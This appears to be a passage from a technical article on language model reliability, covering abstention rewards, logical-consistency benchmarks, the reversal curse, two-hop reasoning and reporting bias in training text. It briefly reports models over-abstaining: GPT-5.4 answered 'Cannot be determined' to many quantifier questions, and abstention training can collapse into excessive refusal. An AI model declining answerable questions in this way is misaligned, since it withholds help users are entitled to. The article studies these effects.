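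Per 100 questions, these averages imply about 55 right and 26 wrong answers at the low target, and 41 right and 10 wrong at the high one. The model gave up about 14 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones, which improves its score if a wrong answer loses at least as many points as a right one earns. But its 81 percent accuracy on the questions it answered is below the 90 percent target, so with the matching penalty of 9, it would still score lower than if it always abstained.

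A simpler method uses fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that a right-or-wrong reward gives an abstention and a made-up answer the same score, so training doesn't favor either. The three-value reward scores the abstention higher.

Training with these three rewards can make a model abstain before it has found the right answers. When *KARL* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, many early groups of responses contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, so training pushed the model toward abstaining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. As a remedy, it proposes a reward close to Damani and colleagues', but with more weight on correctness than on calibration. If correctness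 had less weight, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence could earn more than a sincere attempt with a small, accurately stated chance of being right.

Another solution is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search for information. It first measures how often an earlier version of the model answers each question correctly. If that fraction is $p$, the basic reward for abstaining is $1-p$. Abstaining earns 0.2 on a question that the earlier version got right 80 percent of the time, and 0.9 on one it got right 10 percent of the time. The method also penalizes the model for abstaining too often overall.

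*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, which rarely abstained, with a reward based on checking its answers against retrieved documents. Afterwards, the model abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and on 27.5 percent of those in GPQA, a science test. Its accuracy fell by less than 15 percent in relative terms, so most of the abstentions replaced wrong answers.

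### Search and new facts

Web search gives the model facts it lacks, while the methods above only change the training objective. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 got 49 percent of the SimpleQA questions right with default settings. With web search it got 95.1 percent, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and even the older GPT-4o got 90 percent. An estimated 3 percent or so of the benchmark's entries contain errors, so there is little room for improvement. The runs may differ in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to explain without search.

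SimpleQA suits search because each question has a short answer that someone has published. In HalluHard's longer conversations, models with search still often made claims that their cited sources didn't support. Search also can't find a birthday that nobody has put online. Kalai and colleagues point out that their proof covers models with search too, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Search does little to prevent errors such as miscounting letters.

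Developers can also try to add facts through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucination but later increased it. This is probably because the training rewards a model for stating facts it hasn't stored, which may teach it to guess when it meets other unfamiliar questions. If so, adding more such examples could make hallucination worse, and stopping training early would help.

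Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the new material. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on mathematics with their calibration reward. On other subjects, it had a lower calibration error than without the fine-tuning (0.18 instead of 0.25), but also lower accuracy (43.8 instead of 50.9 percent). They suspect that the model lost some of what it had learned before. Supplying a new fact through search avoids this risk because it adds the fact to the context without changing the model's parameters.

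## Logical inconsistency: definitions, tests and results

Abstention and web search reduce false statements, but a model's answers can still contradict one another. Answers are logically consistent if they can all be true together. In the table, P and Q are statements and R is a relation between two things.

| Kind of consistency | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Never affirm both P and not-P | Canberra is the capital of Australia, and Canberra is not the capital of Australia |
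| Entailment | If P implies Q, never affirm P and deny Q | Rex is a spaniel, but Rex is not a dog |
| Transitivity | For relations such as "older than", R(a, b) and R(b, c) require R(a, c) | Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, and Cal is older than Ann |
| Symmetry | For relations such as "sibling of", R(a, b) requires R(b, a) | Ann is Ben's sibling, but Ben is not Ann's sibling |
| Agreement across paraphrases | Questions with the same meaning get compatible answers | The factory opened in 1962, but its opening year was 1971 |
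| Agreement across repeated runs | The same question gets compatible answers each time | DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai |

Different answers can be consistent with each other. A model that is asked twice for a European capital and answers "Paris" once and "Rome" once has not contradicted itself. Declining to answer isn't a contradiction either. A model may correctly name someone's mother but fail to name the mother's child, a gap called the reversal curse. This is an inconsistency only if the model gives a wrong name or denies the relationship.

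Inconsistency is different from inaccuracy. A model that always says bats are blind, however the user words the question, is consistent but wrong. When a model gives two contradictory answers, though, at least one must be false, so a grader can find some errors without knowing the right answer.

Models also give contradictory answers when they give in to a user's pressure, as they did in the experiment by Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, but there the user's messages have changed the context. If a user supplies real evidence, a model should change its answer. The tests below involve no pressure from a user.

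### Why accuracy does not settle consistency

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and their negations, and gets 90 right in each set. If its errors fall on the same ten pairs, all 100 pairs are consistent. For example, it might answer yes to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and no to "Is Sydney not the capital of Australia?" Both answers are wrong, but they don't contradict each other. If the errors fall on different pairs, 20 pairs are contradictory and 80 are consistent. If the errors are independent, the model on average gets both answers right in 81 pairs and both wrong in one, so 82 are consistent.

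In general, if the two accuracies are $a$ and $b$ and add up to at least 1, the share of consistent pairs $C$ satisfies

$$a+b-1\;\le\;C\;\le\;1-|a-b|$$

and with independent errors it equals $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$.

Many consistency tests use a stricter measure, the share of sets in which every answer is right. In the example, this share is between 80 and 90 percent, and it is 81 percent if errors are independent. The share also falls as the sets get larger. With five questions per set and independent errors, a model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly gets 59 percent of the sets completely right, even if no version is especially hard for it.

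### Controlled reformulation

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests which rewrites of a question cause models to contradict themselves. It uses 350 families of five questions, each made up of an original question and four rewrites, which a model must answer with "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". One original question gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining and the fact that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. A rewrite may replace the rule with its contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, it is not raining), add a double negation, or reverse the question so that the right answer becomes "No". Passive voice is used as a control because it changes the wording but not the logic.

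A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are right. Each of the last three columns of the table shows how often a model got both the original and that column's rewrite right.

| Model | Original right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
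| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's failures are real contradictions. It got only four of the 350 original questions wrong but failed 139 families, so in at least 135 families it answered the original correctly and a rewrite incorrectly. The larger GPT-5.4 failed 47 families, including 25 of the 50 on nested negation, which use questions such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's score on nested negation rose from 50 to 94 percent. Prompting the models to think step by step made almost no difference to overall consistency.

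GPT-5.4's overall score didn't improve with reasoning because its score on quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some", fell from 92 to 20 percent. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and Gu and Chen graded all of these answers as wrong. They attributed the answers to excessive caution, but some may be defensible. In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" doesn't imply that some unicorns are white, because there may be no unicorns. The model gave this response to 24 of the 50 original questions and to 26 of the 50 in each of two rewrites, a pattern that would fit if about half of the families depended on a step like this.

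The wording could also cause problems elsewhere. A plain "No" to "Is the ground not wet?" can mean that it isn't wet or that it is. Gu and Chen label one rewrite a contrapositive, but it is a question about a claim: "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" Still, o4-mini got all five versions right in 96.9 percent of families, so ambiguous wording can't explain most of GPT-5.4-mini's failures.

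The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Gu and Chen generated the families from templates, so a model that does badly on one template can fail many families. Even if the 50 nested negation families were independent, the margin of error on a score of 50 percent would be about 14 percentage points. Gu and Chen also suggest that nested negation is much harder for language models than for people, but they didn't give people the same questions, and people answering quickly would probably get some triple negations wrong too.

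### Answers that stay the same under negation

Open-ended questions test negation in another way. A model that answers "Madrid" both to "What is the capital of Spain?" and to "What is not the capital of Spain?" has contradicted itself. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) takes questions from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, and adds four negated versions of each, with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The data set has 105,048 examples. Each model received the original and negated questions separately, and the paper counts only cases in which the model answered the original correctly.

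The eight models changed their answer in only 28.9 percent (Llama 3.1 8B) to 62.6 percent (Gemma 3 27B) of these cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 48.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3 percent. When models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. Larger Gemma 3 models did better, with the rate rising from 39.1 percent at 4 billion parameters to 47.4 percent at 12 billion and 62.6 percent at 27 billion.

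Some of these repeated answers may be reasonable guesses about what the user meant. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a person reading the question on a form might assume "not" was a typo. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but a grammatical question can still be strange. No untrained model came close to a perfect score, unlike in Gu and Chen's test, so there is no comparable evidence that the questions are easy to understand as intended.

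Two other findings suggest that typing errors are not the whole explanation. Models tended to give one answer more often than others to negated questions of a given type, and they repeated their original answer more often when it was also this common answer. For example, a model that often answers "Paris" to negated questions about cities is especially likely to say that Paris is not the capital of France. If models were simply ignoring "not" as a mistake, there would be no reason for this pattern.

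Yoon and colleagues also examined attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" weakened the heads that retrieve the original answer, while other parts of the network promoted a favored alternative. When the model successfully changed its answer, the share of one head's attention that went to tokens such as "Spain" fell from about 36 percent to 8.6 percent. When the model repeated itself, the share fell only from 38.1 percent to 17.2 percent. So the negation affected the model even in the failed cases, but too weakly to change the answer. When the researchers doubled the effect of negation on the neurons that promote alternatives, the model stopped repeating itself in about 41 percent of those cases.

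This mechanism also helps explain why models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. A model has to retrieve "Madrid" to use it as the answer to exclude, but this network mostly acts to suppress it, which is harder when the association with Spain is strong. More text that links the two could therefore make the problem worse. Fine-tuning a model to suppress confident answers more strongly raised the rate of changed answers from 58 to 97 percent on new questions of the kind used in training.

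### Contradictions about order, place and family

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested whether 12 models judge relations consistently. The models compared pairs of items by date, pairs of American cities and states by location, and members of a family tree by kinship. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline can fit all three answers.

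To measure this, they draw an arrow for each answer, arrange the items in an order that fits most of the arrows, and count those that point backward. With $N$ items and $E_{\text{rev}}$ backward arrows, the inconsistency score is

$$I=\frac{E_{\text{rev}}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

The models compare each pair in both directions, so 20 items produce 380 answers. A model that always says the first item came earlier gives two opposite answers for every pair. Any order of the items then contradicts 190 of the 380 answers, and the model's score is 190/190, or 100 percent. The score counts contradictions between the two directions as well as failures of transitivity. It can be somewhat too high because finding the best possible order takes too much computation, so the method uses a good order that may not be the best.

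Here are some of the scores when the models had to rely on their own knowledge (lower is better). The first three columns are sets of 20 items to compare by date:

| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent | Cities, east–west | Cities, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
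| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 82.2% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 74.8% | 75.1% |

Missing knowledge probably explains some of the contradictions. If a model hasn't learned two dates, its separate answers about them are guesses, which easily conflict. Some of the east–west contradictions come from arithmetic errors, because many models had trouble comparing negative longitudes such as −82 and −91.

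In another part of the study, Lin and colleagues supplied all the facts needed to answer. The "inconsistency" they reported there is the share of wrong answers, so a model that reversed every direction on a map would score 100 percent without contradicting itself. The figures are still useful for judging how well models combine relations. GPT-4o made no errors on a fictional map when it received the coordinates of every point. When it received only the distance and direction from each point to the next, and had to add them up, it was wrong more than 70 percent of the time. On the same task, the reasoning model o4-mini had error rates of 0 percent for east–west and about 3 percent for north–south.

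The figures for Qwen3-235B are questionable. Even with the coordinates in the prompt, it was wrong on 63 percent of east–west comparisons and 73 percent of north–south ones. A model that can't compare two numbers should be wrong about half the time, so a misunderstanding about the answer format or the direction of the relation seems more likely. Yet its error rate on the family tree was only 8.8 percent. Lin and colleagues found no clear link between size and consistency on dates among the open models, but this comparison is weak if some scores reflect formatting problems.

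### Humanity's First Exam

The models in that study are mostly from 2024 and 2025. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of questions that are easy for people, covers much newer models. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

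According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants within a family change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. To get credit for a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but on average got only 85.8 percent of families completely right (range 80.5 to 92.4 percent). All five scored 100 percent when one success in four attempts was enough, so they could solve these tasks but didn't do so every time. The weakest of the 18 models got 18.6 percent of families completely right.

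The drop from about 97 to 86 percent is smaller than independent errors would produce. If every answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right in only 61 percent of families. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a minority of families, on which the models fail repeatedly. As a result, the average accuracy can overstate or understate how well a model performs for someone who uses it for one kind of task.

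The exam measures reliability more broadly than logical consistency, because its family score combines contradictions with other errors. A model contradicts itself if it gives two different answers to the same question about the mugs. If it counts the mugs correctly in one picture but miscounts the objects in another, it has made an error without contradicting itself, because each answer can be judged separately.

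Kelly and colleagues also selected the questions for difficulty. They kept a newly written question only if at least one of five earlier models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, even though at least three of four raters had answered each original question in the final set correctly. That average is lower than the best models' single-try scores, and people would presumably also score lower if they had to be right 16 times.

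Visual perception accounts for 73 percent of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that errors about position, direction or path make up 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects make up 23 percent. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58 percent, so a question with an image was about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as one with only text. Vision doesn't necessarily explain 73 percent of the gap between single tries and whole families, because a model that fails one picture every time adds many wrong answers but loses only one family, while a single slip on a text question also loses a whole family. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, probably because a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the wrong description.

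## Why learned facts do not imply their consequences, and how consistency is enforced

Next-token training treats each text separately. If the training texts are $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log P_\theta\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Each term depends only on the probability of a single text. The term for "Ann is Ben's sister" shrinks when the model makes those words more probable in that order, but it does not depend on the probability the model gives to "Ben is Ann's sibling".

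Training a model on one text also changes its predictions on other texts, because the same parameters produce all of them. A model that has learned a fact in a few wordings can often answer a question about it in a new wording. But this generalization is a side effect of how the network stores the fact, and the loss on the training text is the same whether or not it occurs.

### The reversal curse

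A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* with invented people, whom no model could have read about. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 that put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They also included another 30 facts in both orders, so the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

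| Order in training | Correct, question in the same order | Correct, question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is low partly because descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly than names. On reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it showed no sign of partial learning either.

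*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence isn't always valid. For example, "Rex is a spaniel" doesn't imply that a given spaniel is Rex. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by using descriptions that fit only one person.

They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It correctly named the celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, for example giving Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When asked to name the celebrity child of each parent it had identified, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. This evidence is less direct, because outsiders don't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions are still harder for newer models, except in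 multiple-choice form.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the gradient is the cause. Training on "A is B" changes what the network retrieves when it reads A, because that makes B more probable. Changing what it retrieves when it reads B would be useful later, but wouldn't lower the loss on this sentence.

If so, training a model to predict A from B should help. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, got about 80 percent on a reversal task on which Llama got 0. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested the idea more directly in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They gave Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary left-to-right model, each sentence twice, first with some words blanked out and then in full. When the name was blank in the first copy, the model saw the description before it had to write the name, and its accuracy on reversed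 facts about invented celebrities rose from near 0 to 45 percent. When they never blanked out the name, accuracy fell back to 0.

Even the successful models seem to have stored each fact twice, once per direction. The network's activity for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found no linear transformation that turned one into the other. They did not test for nonlinear transformations, so a more complicated link could exist.

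A model may be able to answer reversed questions without seeing any reversed facts in training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These contain no information about who is married to whom, but a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters then answered up to 50 percent of reversed questions, compared with almost none before. For a one-layer network, Ma and colleagues prove that training on forward facts alone leaves the wrong names as probable as the right one. Gradient descent favors simple weights, and with the extra sentences, the simplest weights that fit the data also contain the reverse links. The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", which real models do only approximately.

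In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) propose a more direct remedy, which is to train on every text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. They note that the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. A rare fact may well appear in only one order.

The problem almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models of four sizes a sentence in one order and asked for the reverse, and all four scored between 97 and 100 percent. The network can find the description in the prompt and copy the name beside it, whichever came first, without retrieving the fact from its parameters.

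### Two-step questions

To answer "Who created Kevin's favorite programming language?", a model must know that Kevin's favorite is Python and who created Python. Models often know both facts but fail when they have to answer immediately, without first writing out that Kevin's favorite is Python.

Correct answers can be misleading too. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" just because that country and her name often appear together.

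Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out such shortcuts by using invented facts. They got very different results depending on where Llama 3 8B had met the two facts:

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance level |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
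| The prompt, among facts about other people | Above chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | About 20% |

GPT-4o also scored at chance level in the first setup, although it could recall the individual facts. In the last setup, Llama recalled over 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the old ones. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have scored about 64 percent.

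One possible cause is the order of the network's layers. Each token passes through them once, so if the network retrieves the bridge in layer 20, it is too late to use it to look up a second fact stored in layer 10. But when Balesni and colleagues trained the first fact into the early layers and the second into later ones, accuracy stayed at chance level. They suspected instead that training on "Kevin's favorite is Python" teaches the network to output the word "Python", while the second step needs Python as an input for looking up the second fact.

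Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found strong evidence for this. He taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters altered facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and then asked questions such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The models stated the new fact almost perfectly, but got only about 30 percent of the two-step questions right. When Shi replaced the network's activity at the bridge with its activity on reading the new country's name, accuracy roughly doubled. He then built this into the training loss:

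$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+w\,(\mathcal L_{\text{read}}+\mathcal L_{\text{keep}})$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss, and $w$ sets the weight of the others. $\mathcal L_{\text{read}}$ measures the distance between the network's activity after "the country of citizenship of" and the person's name, and its activity after "This is about Japan". $\mathcal L_{\text{keep}}$ penalizes changes for other people. Although the training included no two-step questions, accuracy rose to between 62 and 71 percent, above the 51 to 54 percent that the unaltered models achieved with their original facts.

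Adding two-step examples to the training data has worked less well. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and added two-step statements about some of them. In the best setup, a model correctly answered 76 percent of new two-step questions about those people but only 1 percent about the rest, even though it got 82 percent of one-step questions about the rest right. The examples apparently taught it about particular people rather than a general method.

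*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network that failed in a similar way whenever it had seen the second fact only on its own. Its upper layers had learned to output an answer that the lower layers had already found, not to look one up. Running the same layers twice let the network succeed, because the second pass could do the lookup.

Putting both facts in the prompt avoids the lookup, but irrelevant facts can still cause errors. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to guess at random when the prompt contained distracting premises. Newer models can do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors on two- and three-step questions when the prompt repeated the question and included a lookup table for each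 step.

### Correcting a set of answers

A separate program can also make a model's answers consistent after the model has given them. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered that a magpie is a bird and that birds have wings, but that a magpie doesn't have wings. BeliefBank (Kassner and colleagues, 2021) stores a model's answers and its confidence in each. A weighted constraint solver then looks for the set of yes-or-no answers that best fits both the confidences and a list of rules.

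Suppose a model gives "a swift is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "a swift is an animal" 0.4, and the rule is that all birds are animals. A probability of 0.4 for "yes" means 0.6 for "no". The solver adds up the weights for each combination:

| Swift is a bird | Swift is an animal | Total weight | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | Broken |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | Satisfied |
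| No | No | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | Satisfied |
| No | Yes | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | Satisfied |

The model's own answers have the highest total but break the rule, so the solver picks the second row and changes the answer about animals to "yes". If the rule has exceptions, it can have its own weight, which counts toward a row's total only when that row's answers satisfy the rule. The solver then picks the second row if that weight is more than 0.2. BeliefBank also adds relevant stored answers to the prompt when it queries the model again.

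BeliefBank needs a list of rules, and rules that people take for granted are easy to leave out. Cheng and colleagues describe a solver that was given the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. It couldn't derive that Harry gained knowledge, because its input didn't include the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, instead uses a second model to predict whether one candidate answer implies or contradicts another, and passes these predictions to a solver. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, reaching 499,500 for 1,000 statements.

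The solver cannot check answers against the facts, so it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a model gives "a bat is a bird" a confidence of 0.9 and "a bat lays eggs" 0.4, the solver applies the rule that birds lay eggs and concludes that bats lay eggs. Lin and colleagues saw the same limit when they reversed the comparisons that conflicted with the best overall order and drew a map of the American states from the result. The maps from GPT-4o's and Qwen2-7B's answers were both free of contradictions, but GPT-4o's resembled the real map and Qwen2-7B's was close to random.

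### Training for consistency

LoCo-LMs, from a 2025 paper by Calanzone and colleagues, are trained with a loss that includes a penalty for breaking the rules. The penalty grows with the probability that the model's answers break a rule. In the swift example, if the two answers are independent, the model breaks the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and satisfies it with probability 0.46. The penalty is the negative log of the probability of satisfying the rule, −ln 0.46 = 0.78.

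Raising the probability of "a swift is an animal" to 0.9 cuts the penalty to 0.09. But lowering the probability of "a swift is a bird" to 0.1 instead cuts it further, to 0.06, so the model also needs training on known facts to keep it from becoming consistent but wrong. The trained model can answer without a solver, and its answers in separate conversations are more likely to agree. The penalty acts directly only on the rules and statements used in training.

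Contradictions can also come from the training data. When people compare answers for post-training, they may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. REPAIR, a 2024 method, estimates an overall ranking from the comparisons and generates new comparisons consistent with it. Suppose raters prefer A to B in 9 of 10 comparisons, B to C in 8 of 10, and C to A in 6 of 10. A wins 65 percent of its comparisons, B 45 percent and C 40 percent. The new data then rank A first, B second and C third, which overrules the narrow majority for C over A. If the raters valued different things in different pairs, this removes real information about their preferences.

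### Written reasoning

When a model writes "Kevin's favorite language is Python" before answering, the bridge becomes part of the context, where the model can read it like any other word. In the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, models that scored at chance level when answering immediately were mostly right when they wrote out the steps. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking brought some of its largest gains on reversed questions, probably because a model can generate several candidates and check each in the direction it knows. For example, it can recall who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only if it first generates Tom Cruise as a candidate.

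Reasoning can't supply a missing fact. The reasoning model o4-mini, for example, contradicted itself more often than GPT-4o about the dates of artworks, which it had to remember. Reasoning also doesn't change the model's parameters, so its conclusions don't carry over to a separate conversation and the model has to work out the answer again each time. If it writes 300 tokens of reasoning before a 5-token answer, it generates 61 times as many tokens as answering directly would.

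### What larger models gain

Model size made no difference in the experiments with invented facts. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on reversed questions, and none gave the right name a detectably higher probability than a random one. Karmim and colleagues tested models with 124 to 774 million parameters, all small by current standards. On two-step questions about people for whom there were no two-step examples, accuracy stayed at 1 percent as size increased.

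Newer models do better than older ones on two-step questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of such questions correctly without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 60 percent. The prompts for Opus and Gemini included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the network more computation without writing out any steps. Without the numbers, Opus scored 17 percent and Gemini 46 percent. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance level. The Gemini scores are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off and had to be worked around.

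These models also differ in training data and methods, so the improvement can't be credited to size alone. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. For reversed facts, more training text helps if some of it states the fact in the other order. Such text is likely to exist for a head of state, but much less likely for someone who appears only in a celebrity's biography.

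## Reporting bias: what people leave out of text

Some facts rarely appear in training text because everyone already knows them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) introduced the term "reporting bias" for such mismatches between the world and what people write about it. The paper discussed programs that collected general knowledge by counting how often people wrote a claim, on the assumption that more frequent claims were more likely to be true.

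In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" only 725,034 times. Even with "inhaled" and "exhaled" added, breathing had almost a million fewer mentions. The ranking depends on the counting method. Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims, found breathing more often than murder (41,215 times against 16,890), partly because it discarded mentions of murder that didn't name a victim. But Knext also extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

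For traffic accidents, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with official American statistics for 2006:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions of such crashes in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows.

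### Why people leave things out

The usual explanation for reporting bias comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 described four maxims that cooperative speakers follow. They give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have grounds to believe (quality), stay relevant (relation), and are clear and brief (manner). Reporting bias comes mainly from the maxim of quantity. People rarely mention that a man has two legs, because listeners already assume it, but they do mention it when he has only one.

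What a writer omits also depends on what the writer has already stated. Readers will assume that a Canadian citizen was born in Canada, so writers seldom mention it. They do mention a birthplace outside Canada, as in "an Egyptian-born Canadian".

People also write about what interests them. Everyone knows that murders happen, yet newspapers report them. A scratch on the left bicep is unusual but too trivial to mention. Some common things are also mentioned often. "Brown hair" appears more often in the web text than "red hair" (594,997 times against 382,989), although the difference is far smaller than in the population.

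### Other distortions in training text

Training text can misrepresent the world for other reasons, such as biased sampling of sources, and these need different remedies. Cyc, a hand-written knowledge base, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its only entries for people from that time were about famous ones. Each entry could have been complete and accurate. Adding parish registers, which also cover ordinary people, would have helped, but adding more biographies of famous people would not.

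Writers express social stereotypes about groups, such as the belief that nurses are women, but reporting bias can push word counts in the opposite direction. Writers who assume that a nurse is a woman will specify "male nurse" more readily than "female nurse", while still using "she" for nurses in general.

Rare facts are missing from text because few people know or care about them. A stranger's birthday, for example, may appear in only one obituary, and no reader could have guessed it. Writers also often leave out facts like the color of a banana, because every reader could guess them.

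### How matching the text gives the wrong frequencies

Suppose people write about 10,000 sheep, 9,500 white and 500 black. They mention the color of 1 percent of the white sheep and 40 percent of the black ones. The text then contains 95 white sheep and 200 black sheep. If $p(v)$ is the share of sheep with color $v$ and $m(v)$ is the chance that a writer mentions that color, the share of color $v$ in the text is

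$$P_{\text{text}}(v)=\frac{p(v)\,m(v)}{\sum_u p(u)\,m(u)}$$

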